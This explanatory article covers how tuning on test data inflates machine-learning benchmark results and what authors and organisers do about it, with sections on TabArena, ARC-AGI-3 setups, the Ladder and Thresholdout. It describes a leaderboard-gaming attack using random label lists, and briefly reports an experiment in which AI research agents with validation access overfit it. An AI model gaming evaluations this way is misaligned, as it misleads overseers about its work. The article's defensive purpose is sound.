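Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, showed that without the outer loop, cross-validation can greatly underestimate a tuned classifier's error. They generated random data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could beat chance on new data. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the winning configuration's cross-validation error. This error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one classifier and on 38% for the other, but the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on fresh data. Nested cross-validation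 gave error estimates very close to those on fresh data, both for the random datasets and for others with real differences between the classes.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias, but authors can still overstate their precision. They commonly compute error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. This treats the scores as independent, although the models share most of their training rows. Roth found that 95% intervals built this way had only 55% coverage. Without the division, coverage was about 87%.

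### Weak validation handicaps the baselines

A comparison can also be unfair without leakage if the author's method for choosing configurations is too noisy to find good ones. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier tabular benchmarks and found that nine used a single validation split to choose configurations.

In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences on TabZilla, a benchmark that McElfresh and colleagues published in 2023. They kept the original training and test rows of its 36 hardest datasets, retuned XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a simple neural network (MLP), and added the new results to the original ranking.

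| How the researchers tuned | XGBoost, average rank | MLP, average rank | XGBoost, log loss | MLP, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study: up to 30 configurations, one validation split | 5.56 | 10.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 100 configurations, one validation split | 4.13 | 6.09 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 configurations, five-fold cross-validation | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The retuned MLP beat all 18 models in the original study, although it was not a new kind of model. Some of the gain came from lifting that study's tight limits on time and memory.

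The last row reflects the effect of averaging as well as better selection. With cross-validation, Tschalzev and colleagues averaged the predictions of the five fold models, which usually improves accuracy by itself. Erickson and colleagues saw a related effect in TabArena. When they used a single validation split, all the models did much worse, and the ranking favoured methods that already average several models internally.

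Weak tuning also distorted the original study's explanation of its results. McElfresh and colleagues had looked for dataset properties that predict whether neural networks or tree-based models do better. On the 36 datasets, the correlation between the ratio of rows to columns and the performance difference fell from 0.73 to −0.02 after retuning.

McElfresh and colleagues published their full search results, and at least five later papers compared new methods only with those results. Some of the improvements those papers report may therefore reflect the weak baselines. Tschalzev and colleagues recommend that authors always run at least one strong baseline themselves. They suggest LightGBM, another tree-based method, with 100 configurations, five-fold cross-validation, no time limit and a search space from an established AutoML system.

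### Equal effort

In the final search, an author can give every method the same number of configurations or the same computing time. Using the same number of configurations favours methods that are slow to train, because each configuration takes them more computation. Using the same time favours fast methods and makes the results depend on the hardware. Search spaces should also be equally good. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues used the ranges published by model developers where possible and settled the details with those developers.

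Time limits need external enforcement, and even then searches can overrun. Zhang and Zhao used a separate program to enforce a 60-second limit, with a fixed grace period for searches that overran, and the search phase still took a median of 68 seconds and a maximum of 185. They therefore advise authors to report the time each method actually used.

#### Results as a function of budget

Comparing methods at a single tuning budget can hide a change in their ranking, since method A may lead after ten configurations and method B after 200. If an author saves the validation and test scores of all $N$ randomly sampled configurations, they can estimate the results for smaller budgets without further training.

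Sort the configurations from best to worst validation score, and let $t_i$ be the test score of configuration $i$ in that order. If someone had tried only $k$ of the $N$, drawn at random, they would have chosen configuration $i$ only if it was in their draw and none of the better-ranked ones was. Their expected test score is

$$\bar{t}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} t_i \,\frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

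Suppose four configurations, ranked from best to worst validation score, have test accuracies of 82%, 84%, 81% and 78%. If an author tries two of them at random and keeps the one with the higher validation score, the chances of keeping the first, second and third are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so the expected test accuracy is 82.5%.

| Configurations tried | Expected test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81.25% |
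| 2 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 82.5% |
| 4 | 82% |

The accuracy falls slightly at the end because the configuration with the best validation score is not the best on the test set. This is the overtuning described earlier. The author should report the whole curve, or the accuracy at a budget fixed in advance. Choosing the budget with the highest test accuracy would be tuning on the test set.

The formula works only for random search. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose its next trial, so the author has to keep the trials in order and repeat the search several times.

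### TabArena as a worked example

TabArena uses nested cross-validation, gives each method the same number of tries, and reports results at several levels of effort. Each method can spend up to an hour on one configuration for each outer split, and that hour covers all eight inner fits. Fewer than 1% of configurations reach this limit.

Erickson and colleagues report up to three results for each method:

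- **Default:** the recommended settings, with no search.
- **Tuned:** the configuration with the best inner score out of 201.
- **Tuned and ensembled:** a weighted average of the predictions of several configurations, with weights based on the inner validation predictions.

The table shows Elo ratings for six methods from the first version of the leaderboard. RealMLP, TabM and ModernNCA are neural networks, and the other three use decision trees.

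| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| ModernNCA | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |

Among these six, RealMLP is fourth with default settings, last after tuning and first after ensembling. An author who wanted to promote it could compare its ensembled version with CatBoost's default and report an expected win rate of 69%. But when both methods use their best single configuration, CatBoost has an expected win rate of 67%. The confidence intervals of the top three ensembled methods overlap.

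Searching the same number of configurations took much longer for some models than for others. The full search took a median of 6,565 seconds per 1,000 rows for RealMLP and 417 for LightGBM. CatBoost's default took about seven seconds and still had a higher rating than the tuned RealMLP.

Hardware also affects the comparison. When Erickson and colleagues ran TabM and ModernNCA on CPUs, about 16% of the runs hit the time limit, compared with fewer than 0.1% on GPUs. An author who applied the same limit on a slower machine would underestimate these methods. All methods also share one fixed set-up of 200 random configurations, so the results can't show how much a method's rating depends on which configurations it drew.

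#### What the protocol costs

Tuning one method takes $201 \times 8 = 1{,}608$ fits for each outer split. *GIST* (2026), a paper on training tabular foundation models, reports 594 outer splits across TabArena's 38 classification datasets, so full tuning on these alone would take about 955,000 fits per method. TabArena's whole first study trained about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time.

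Most authors therefore reuse the benchmark's saved results for rival methods. This is valid as long as everyone uses the same rows, and *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) confirms that TabArena's splits are fixed before evaluation. *GIST* reused the tuned results of five conventional baselines and ran only the foundation models itself. Tschalzev and colleagues' warning about saved results still applies, but TabArena's baselines are much stronger than TabZilla's were.

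TabArena-Lite takes less compute, as it has all the datasets but only one outer fold for each. Erickson and colleagues suggest first testing a new method on it with default settings, and optionally with about 25 random configurations. If the method matches rivals that had 200 configurations, it is promising.

### The same model in two setups

Settings outside a model can affect its score much more than hyperparameter tuning does. For example, the non-profit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score without naming the setup.

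ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a page about the previous version of the model, explains the difference between the standard and adapted setups. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and decides which notes to carry forward during a game. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one.

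This gap arose because the model could keep more of its earlier work with the adapted setup, and it isn't evidence of tuning on the test set. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. Choosing the luckiest run couldn't produce a difference that large.

The choice of setup can still change which model wins. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize's list of results gives Fable 97.72%, presumably with an adapted setup, behind Astra's 100%. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would turn Astra's lead of about two points into one of 21.

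Comparisons over time have the same problem. The list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and 99.95% for GPT-6, released in September, but only GPT-5.6's score came from the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With the standard setup for both models, the score still rose from about 8% to 63%.

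ARC Prize considers both setups legitimate because they measure different things. The standard setup shows how models compare through the same interface, and the adapted setup shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize has said it will publish both results with labels. Authors comparing models should decide which of the two they want to measure before running the models, then use the matching setup for every model.

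### When no validation data resembles the test data

Choosing models and hyperparameters on validation data works best when that data resembles the test data, but some benchmarks make the two differ on purpose. In domain generalisation, for example, a model might be trained to recognise objects in photos, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. The author can't tune on sketches, because that would defeat the purpose of the test.

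*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for domain generalization, and compared three ways to choose a configuration.

| Selection rule | Data that guide the choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-out photos, paintings and cartoons | Settings that suit known domains may not suit a new one |
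| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn, with the model trained on the others | Needs many fits, and each model learns from fewer domains |
| Test-domain validation | Held-out sketches | Selection leakage |

They included the third rule to show what a method could achieve with help that a real user wouldn't have. To limit the leakage, they trained each configuration for a fixed number of steps and then scored it once on the held-out test-domain data, which ruled out early stopping.

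When every method had the same hyperparameter search and selection rule, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that authors should label any result chosen with test-domain data. A method that works only when tuned on the test domain, such as sketches, does not generalise to unseen domains as it was designed to.

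Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that pretraining can also leak information about the test domains, because most methods start from a network pretrained on ImageNet labels. They recommend starting from a network pretrained without labels, or from scratch, and testing on several domains.

Tabular data have the same problem when they change over time. Roth compared random splits with splits in time order and found that random splits raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with real timestamps. The effect was close to zero on datasets without real change over time. Authors can therefore validate on the latest part of the training period if the test rows come from a later year, or hold out whole hospitals for validation if the test rows come from new hospitals.

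If the training data contain nothing like the expected change, the safest choice is a rule fixed in advance, such as using the default settings or validating on the training domain. Authors can also report a score tuned on the test domain if they label it as an upper limit.

### What to disclose

Readers can't tell from a results table how an author chose the models in it. The next table gives example entries for an invented paper.

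| What to disclose | Example | How readers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried per method | 100 for the new method and for each baseline | Check for equal effort |
| Data that guided each choice | Settings: inner folds. Training length: inner folds. Architecture: 40 development datasets | Spot test tuning |
| Development datasets | A list of names, versions and IDs, including those used for earlier versions of the model | Exclude them |
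| Time used | Median of 70 seconds with a 60-second limit | Check that the limit worked |
| Test evaluations | Two, because the first run had a bug | Judge how often a score could have influenced a decision |
| Setup outside the model | Prompts, tools and memory settings for every model | Compare models under the same conditions |

The number of configurations tried is especially useful if the author chose among them on the test set. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy on 2,000 test rows after trying 50 configurations on them. The standard error is 0.89 points, so the bound on the excess from the search, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is 2.5 points. This bound usually overestimates the excess, but it works as a quick check. A lead of more than 2.5 points is too large for the search alone to explain, but a lead of one point could be luck.

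Authors should record what guided each choice when they make it, because this is hard to reconstruct later. These choices include changes they make by hand after looking at scores.

Disclosure also helps when a protocol falls short of the ideal. *GIST* states that one of its protocols, which reuses hyperparameters from elsewhere, "is not nested cross-validation", so readers can judge results from that protocol more cautiously.

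### Rivals with test-tuned scores

If a rival's published score comes from tuning on the test set, an author who follows the rules can lose to a worse method. The best solution is to rerun the rival with the same validation protocol. The author can also tune their own method on the test set, with the same number of tries as the rival, and report that result separately. In this invented example, both developers tried 30 configurations:

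| Method | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 82.9% (rerun by the author) | 84.0% (published) |
| New method | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The new method leads by 0.8 points in the first column and 0.6 in the second. Comparing its validation-tuned 83.7% with the rival's published 84.0% would wrongly put the rival ahead. The opposite mistake, comparing its 84.6% with the rival's 82.9%, would inflate the new method's lead to 1.7 points.

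If the rival's code isn't available, the author can fill in only the second column. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning every method on the test set usually preserves their ranking when the searches are similar and the leads are not too small. If the rival's developers didn't report how many configurations they tried, the author can't match their search, so a narrow lead in either direction means little. In every case, the author should label test-tuned scores in the table itself, since later papers often copy the numbers without the surrounding text.

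## How can benchmark organisers limit leakage from tuning?

The rules in the previous section protect a comparison only if its authors follow them. Organisers can also design a benchmark so that tuning on its test data is harder or helps less. They can reserve datasets for testing, label suspect entries, limit the feedback from hidden tests, or keep adding new data.

### Separate datasets for development and testing

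The simplest safeguard is to divide a collection of datasets into two groups. Developers may use the first group as often as they like, and the published ranking covers only the second. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Tülu 3, a family of language models from 2024. The team used benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K during development and kept others, such as MMLU-Pro, for the final evaluation. The two groups weren't fully separate, because MMLU-Pro contains many questions from MMLU.

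For a held-out split to work, the rules have to cover tuning as well as training. *BatchBench* (2026), a leaderboard for models that classify microscope images of cells, bars entrants from using data from four held-out sources "for training, pre-training, or model selection". Entrants must also publish their training code, which other researchers can check for forbidden data, but the code may not show that someone picked a checkpoint by hand.

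A split also leaves fewer datasets for the ranking. If TabArena's organisers reserved 25 of its 51 datasets for development, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would rise from 7.0 to 9.8 percentage points.

#### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out tuning avoids that loss and suits the portfolios of settings that AutoML systems use. To score a portfolio on one dataset, its developer builds it from results on all the others, then repeats this for every dataset in the collection.

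In this invented example, the portfolio has room for only one configuration, P or Q. The developer chooses the one with the lower average error on the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Error of P | Error of Q | Choice based on the other three | Error of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | P | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | P | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% | P | 16% |
| 4 | 8% | 14% | Q | 14% |
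| Average | 14% | 15.25% | | 15.5% |

A developer who used all four datasets would choose P and report an error of 14%. P's advantage comes entirely from dataset 4, so the developer would not choose it when that dataset is left out, and the reported error would rise to 15.5%.

The procedure needs no extra training if the developer has saved every configuration's scores. It takes much more compute for foundation models trained on real tables, because the developer would have to repeat pretraining for each dataset left out.

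Related datasets can still leak information. TabRepo, a public collection of tuning results on 200 real datasets, is a common source for portfolios. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) used it to choose settings for TabArena, but had to remove 18 datasets that overlapped with TabArena or shared a source with it.

#### Tuning on synthetic tables only

Chistyakov and colleagues also tested a method that needs no such check, because it chooses settings without using real datasets. For each type of model, they trained 4,000 configurations on 4,000 artificial tables from TabICLv2's generator, about 16 million fits. They then built a short list one configuration at a time, adding the one that most improved the list's win rate against random lists of the same length.

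On BeyondArena, LightGBM with an extra data-preparation step scored higher in every group of datasets with a list of 25 settings chosen this way than with a random list. The gain ranged from 5 to 76 Elo points. Other models gained less, and in some groups they did worse than with a random list, most often on grouped or time-ordered data.

Real datasets were more useful for small searches. After roughly half a million to a million fits, lists of 200 settings chosen on the artificial tables did better on TabArena than lists chosen on the 182 remaining TabRepo datasets. With the largest search, their win rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher. Chistyakov and colleagues think the lists chosen on TabRepo had started to overfit its datasets.

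Some knowledge of real data can still influence the settings through the people who designed the generator and the configuration ranges, but much less than choosing settings by benchmark scores would.

### Leakage labels on leaderboards

Organisers who can't keep developers away from the test data can ask them to declare what they used. Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* is a leaderboard for time-series forecasting with downloadable test data. Developers submit a file with their results that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the model trained on data that overlaps with the test datasets. Readers can sort the leaderboard by this answer.

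According to the update log on GIFT-Eval's leaderboard page, the organisers added this label on 5 August 2025, after several independent groups asked for fairer comparisons. Twenty days later they added a "zero-shot" label for pretrained models that have no test leakage and haven't used GIFT-Eval's training data. That data covers earlier periods of the same series, so training on it doesn't count as test leakage.

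Neither label covers leakage from model selection. A developer can train fifty models on clean data, score them all on GIFT-Eval, submit the best one, and still truthfully answer "No" and call the model zero-shot.

The labels also depend on developers knowing what is in their training data. Meyer and colleagues found a possible overlap between the data used to train TimesFM and the data its developers used to test it. The developers of another model, Sundial, wrote that they had removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but didn't list the datasets. Since October 2025, the leaderboard has also shown whether developers published their evaluation code, which helps others check a score but not the training data.

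Some researchers use the labels to decide which models to compare. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), which presents a new forecasting method, leaves out TimesFM's first version and Lag-Llama because their developers had declared leakage. It keeps the newer TimesFM-2.5, which has no such label. Leaving them out can't have changed the top of the ranking, because the two excluded models' errors were 8% and 23% higher than those of a simple baseline that repeats the previous season.

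*TS-Arena* (2025) objects that a leakage label doesn't make a score comparable. Measuring how much a model gained from leakage would require a version of the same model trained without the overlapping data, which the leaderboard doesn't have.

### Hidden test sets and submission limits

If organisers keep the test answers private, developers can't train on them or use them to score models themselves. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 Thai legal questions, has a test split that its organisers never publish, a public validation split and a reserve. On the hidden split, 13 models scored within 0.07 points of their scores on the whole benchmark, so the smaller test loses little precision.

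The public split also helps to detect leakage. Since the organisers made the two splits alike, if a model does much better on the public questions, its developers have probably trained or tuned it on them. *NitiBench+* gives an earlier example from arithmetic, in which researchers wrote a private version of a public benchmark and several families of models did up to 13% worse on it.

Every score that organisers report reveals something about the hidden answers. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If all these entries had a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of a score would be 4.9 points, and the best of 10,000 independent scores would be about 19 points too high. If the errors had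 a correlation of 0.9, the best score would still be 6 points too high. Real entries differ in skill, so luck probably raised the best score by less than this.

Organisers can limit how many scores each participant gets. *GNN-CB* (2026), a competition for neural networks that work on graphs, allows human participants five training runs per task for tuning and one final submission. Participants see only validation scores while they tune. Everyone must also use the same random seed, so participants can't pick the seed that scores best. The limit on submissions is easy to enforce because the organisers do the scoring, but the limit on training runs depends more on participants' honesty.

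*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a challenge whose organisers released the test images only 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team. They then ran the leading teams' code on a second test set that nobody outside the organising team had seen. The rankings on the two sets were similar, so the organisers saw no sign of tuning on the first. This check took more work because they had to run the teams' models themselves.

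A second test set may be too small to show whether entries overfitted the first. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents in which one entry scored 45.45 on the public tasks and 63.64 on the hidden ones. On the hidden tasks it would have ranked above several entries that had beaten it by 18 points on the public ones. The organisers conclude that those rivals had overfitted the public tasks. However, the two scores equal 5/11 and 7/11, which suggests that each set may have had only 11 tasks. If so, each score has a standard error of about 15 points, and a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

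### The Ladder

Limits on submissions also restrict honest teams. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that accepts any number of submissions but gives away less about each one. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser fixes a step $\eta$, such as one percentage point.
2. When a model arrives, the organiser measures its error on the hidden test set.
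3. If this error is lower than the displayed score by more than $\eta$, the organiser displays the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise, the displayed score stays the same.

The table follows one team through six submissions with a step of one point.

| Submission | Error on the hidden test set | Error needed for a new score | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | any | 24% |
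| 2 | 23.6% | below 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.7% | below 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 22.2% | below 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 25.1% | below 22% | 23% |
| 6 | 21.4% | below 22% | 21% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown submission 4 scoring half a point higher than submission 3, and the team might have built on a difference that was due only to luck. With the Ladder, the team can't tell whether submission 4 or submission 5 was better.

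#### The error bound

Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the true error of the best model submitted so far. If $R(f_i)$ is the true error of submission $i$, $R_t$ is the score displayed after $t$ submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples, they prove that

$$\Pr\left\{\left|\min_{i \le t} R(f_i) - R_t\right| > \varepsilon + \eta\right\} \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

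The proof counts the sequences of feedback that a team could receive. With a step of one point, the displayed score can fall at most about 100 times, and a list of when it fell, and to what value, describes everything the team has learned. This limits the number of possible lists, and therefore the number of models that the team could submit in response. Adding up the chance of a misleading score for each of those models gives the bound.

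A small step gives finer scores but allows more feedback. With the best compromise, the error after $k$ submissions is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so thousands of extra submissions barely affect the guarantee, which is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the first formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the displayed score is within about 22 points of the true score. With a million examples, the margin falls to 3.5 points.

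A later paper, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), improved the rate from $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$ by adding randomness to the algorithm. No leaderboard can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, because the best of $k$ scores is partly due to luck even if nobody uses the feedback.

#### A test with random guesses

The Ladder did far better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt tested it with an attack that needs no model at all, on a task with two possible labels:

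1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test example, submit the label that most of these lists contain.

Each list that the attacker keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 public test labels, a normal approximation gives a public accuracy of about 61%, although the final list is no better than guessing on other data.

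Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones. A leaderboard that reported scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did at the time, gave strongly inflated scores. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by keeping only the lists that had improved the displayed score. Even then, the inflation was no more than expected from picking the best of that many random lists, about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

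Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. Because that competition had shown little overfitting, the replay shows only that the Ladder barely changes a ranking that was already fair. Their simulated attack is the only test of whether it protects against overfitting.

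#### Choosing the step automatically

A fixed step can be too small at the start of a competition and too large at the end. Blum and Hardt therefore used a version in their experiments that sets the step from the data. It compares the new model with the previous best on each test example, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and displays a new score only if the error has fallen by more than $s/\sqrt{n}$. If two models disagree in correctness on 10% of 4,000 examples, the new one's error has to be about half a percentage point lower for its score to be displayed.

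#### Where the Ladder is weak

A team with several accounts can get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts no longer help.

The Ladder gives new feedback only when a model sets a record, but on a leaderboard with many rankings, a model that isn't the most accurate may still set a record for another criterion. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies this case and proposes a version of the Ladder called the Frontier Ladder.

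Researchers have also applied the idea to AI agents that do machine learning research. In an experiment in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), an agent was told only whether each model beat the best one so far. On classification tasks, this let the researchers calculate valid error margins for the accuracy of all the agent's models, even though the agent kept reusing the same data. Agents with direct access to the validation data could overfit it.

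Blum and Hardt think the Ladder may also explain why years of reuse have often done little damage to public benchmarks, because researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous record behave as if they were using the Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, developed a related method for analysts who want to check many ideas on one held-out dataset. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to a training set but answers questions about the holdout itself. It needs a threshold, a noise level and a budget:

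1. The analyst submits a model.
2. The algorithm compares its score on the training set with its score on the holdout.
3. If the two are within the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score plus random noise and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

In this invented example, the threshold is four points, the noise is about one point and the budget is two. The example leaves out the small amount of noise that the algorithm also adds to the threshold.

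| Model | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 2 |
| B | 84.0% | 83.1% | 84.0% | 2 |
| C | 92.0% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 1 |
| D | 95.0% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 0 |
| E | 85.0% | 84.0% | none | 0 |

For models A and B, the analyst learns only that the training score is roughly right. The analyst learns more from the holdout only when a model has overfitted the training data.

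The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing a single example alters the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees only such answers can't easily overfit. If $\varepsilon$ covers the whole exchange, the chance that the chosen model's holdout score is more than $\varepsilon$ from its true score is at most

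$$6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 10,000 holdout examples and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, this is less than 0.1%. Thresholdout itself can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them count against the budget.

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated data with 10,000 columns and unrelated labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples. A simulated analyst picked the 500 columns that seemed most closely related to the labels, checked them on the holdout and built a classifier from them. Measured on the ordinary holdout, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate, and still found a good classifier when 20 of the columns were related to the labels.

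Thresholdout's answers can be off by about the size of its threshold, which was four points in this experiment, and many leaderboard leads are smaller than that. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment.

Models that fit their training data almost perfectly, such as random forests, would use up the budget quickly, because their training score is nearly always far above their holdout score. The proof also holds with any second dataset in place of the training set, so an organiser could compare the holdout score with a validation score instead.

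### New datasets

Organisers can also replace test data that developers have seen too often. Erickson and colleagues call TabArena a living benchmark because a team of maintainers updates its models, datasets and rules. Good new datasets are hard to find, though. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. Every method must also be run on each new dataset. Under TabArena's rules, tuning one method on one new dataset with fewer than 2,500 rows takes about 48,000 fits.

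#### BeyondArena

BeyondArena, which extends TabArena to harder kinds of tables, is the largest recent renewal. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced it, its organisers chose 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates, and at least one curator reviewed each of them by hand. The experiments cost about $50,000 and took 16 years of computing time. The organisers also offer a reduced version that uses fewer splits of each dataset and needs about a fifth of the computation.

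Not all of BeyondArena's datasets are new to developers. Many candidate datasets came from 21 earlier benchmark studies, and others from public sites such as Kaggle and OpenML. Developers may already have used datasets from the older benchmarks to guide the design of their models. BeyondArena is therefore a better test of new kinds of task than of performance on unseen tables.

BeyondArena at least gave developers of models released before it no overall score to tune on. Developers of later models, such as TabPFN-3.5, could already see that foundation models did badly on its harder categories. When Chistyakov and colleagues compared 58 methods in November 2026, the six best were all pretrained foundation models. Their tuned version of LightGBM came seventh, but it beat Kumo-Tabular, one of the six, on grouped, time-ordered and large data.

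Some of that progress is surely real, but the benchmark can no longer show how much. Its datasets have been public since June, so developers of later models could use them to compare versions. Organisers could make any effect of this visible by recording when each dataset entered the benchmark and ranking models separately on datasets newer than the models.

Organisers may also have an interest in the results. Several of BeyondArena's organisers, for example, build models that it ranks. They disclose this and publish their code and data so that others can check their work. But developers who help choose the datasets know them before anyone else.

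#### Data that doesn't exist yet

Forecasting benchmarks can limit leakage by testing models on events they could not have seen in training. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark that records the date of every task, and recommends testing a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The paper argues that datasets that are only unused so far are a weaker safeguard, because few remain and the next generation of models may train on them.

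Testing a model on events after its knowledge cutoff prevents overlap with its training data, but not selection leakage. If the training data ends in January and the developers release the model in June, they could have chosen the checkpoint by its forecasts for February to May. A test avoids both problems only if it uses events after the release.

TS-Arena collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no one can tune on them. However, a year-ahead forecast takes a year to score, and a short test period may happen to suit one model. This approach is rarely possible with ordinary tabular data, although organisers can do something similar by testing on records that a hospital or company collects after the submission deadline.

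*It's TIME* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, relies on fresh datasets. Once the organisers publish these datasets, developers can tune on them, as they can on BeyondArena.

### Which safeguards depend on honesty?

The safeguards differ in what a dishonest developer could do without being noticed, and in what they miss even if every developer is honest.

| Safeguard | What organisers have to trust | What it misses when everyone is honest |
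|---|---|---|
| Separate test datasets with public answers | Developers don't look at their test scores | Related datasets in both groups |
| Tuning on synthetic tables | Developers don't compare lists on real benchmarks | Knowledge of real data in the generator |
| Leakage labels and exclusion lists | Developers keep and publish complete records | Renamed copies, and all selection leakage if the label covers only training |
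| Hidden test set with few submissions | Teams don't use extra accounts | The luck of the best entry |
| The Ladder | Teams don't use extra accounts, unless each place has its own Ladder | A small remainder of the same luck |
| Reusable holdout | Analysts can reach the holdout only through the algorithm | Errors smaller than the threshold |
| Outcomes that don't exist yet | Developers submit forecasts on time | Luck in a short test period |

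The first three rows describe most current tabular benchmarks, including TabArena and BeyondArena, because anyone can download their test labels. The same applies to the lists of development datasets that evaluators use to exclude parts of TALENT. Hiding these labels now would achieve little because copies are already public. A hidden test for tabular models would need tables that have never been published, and the organisers would have to run the models themselves or give out only the inputs.

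Researchers value public data because it lets them reuse saved results, find errors in datasets and check each other's scores. A fully private benchmark would take this away. Organisers could keep a public benchmark and add a small private one for the final ranking, as the NTIRE organisers did. Even 20 private tables would expose a model whose large lead came from tuning on the public ones. But they couldn't reliably rank models with similar performance, because a win rate over 20 datasets has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.
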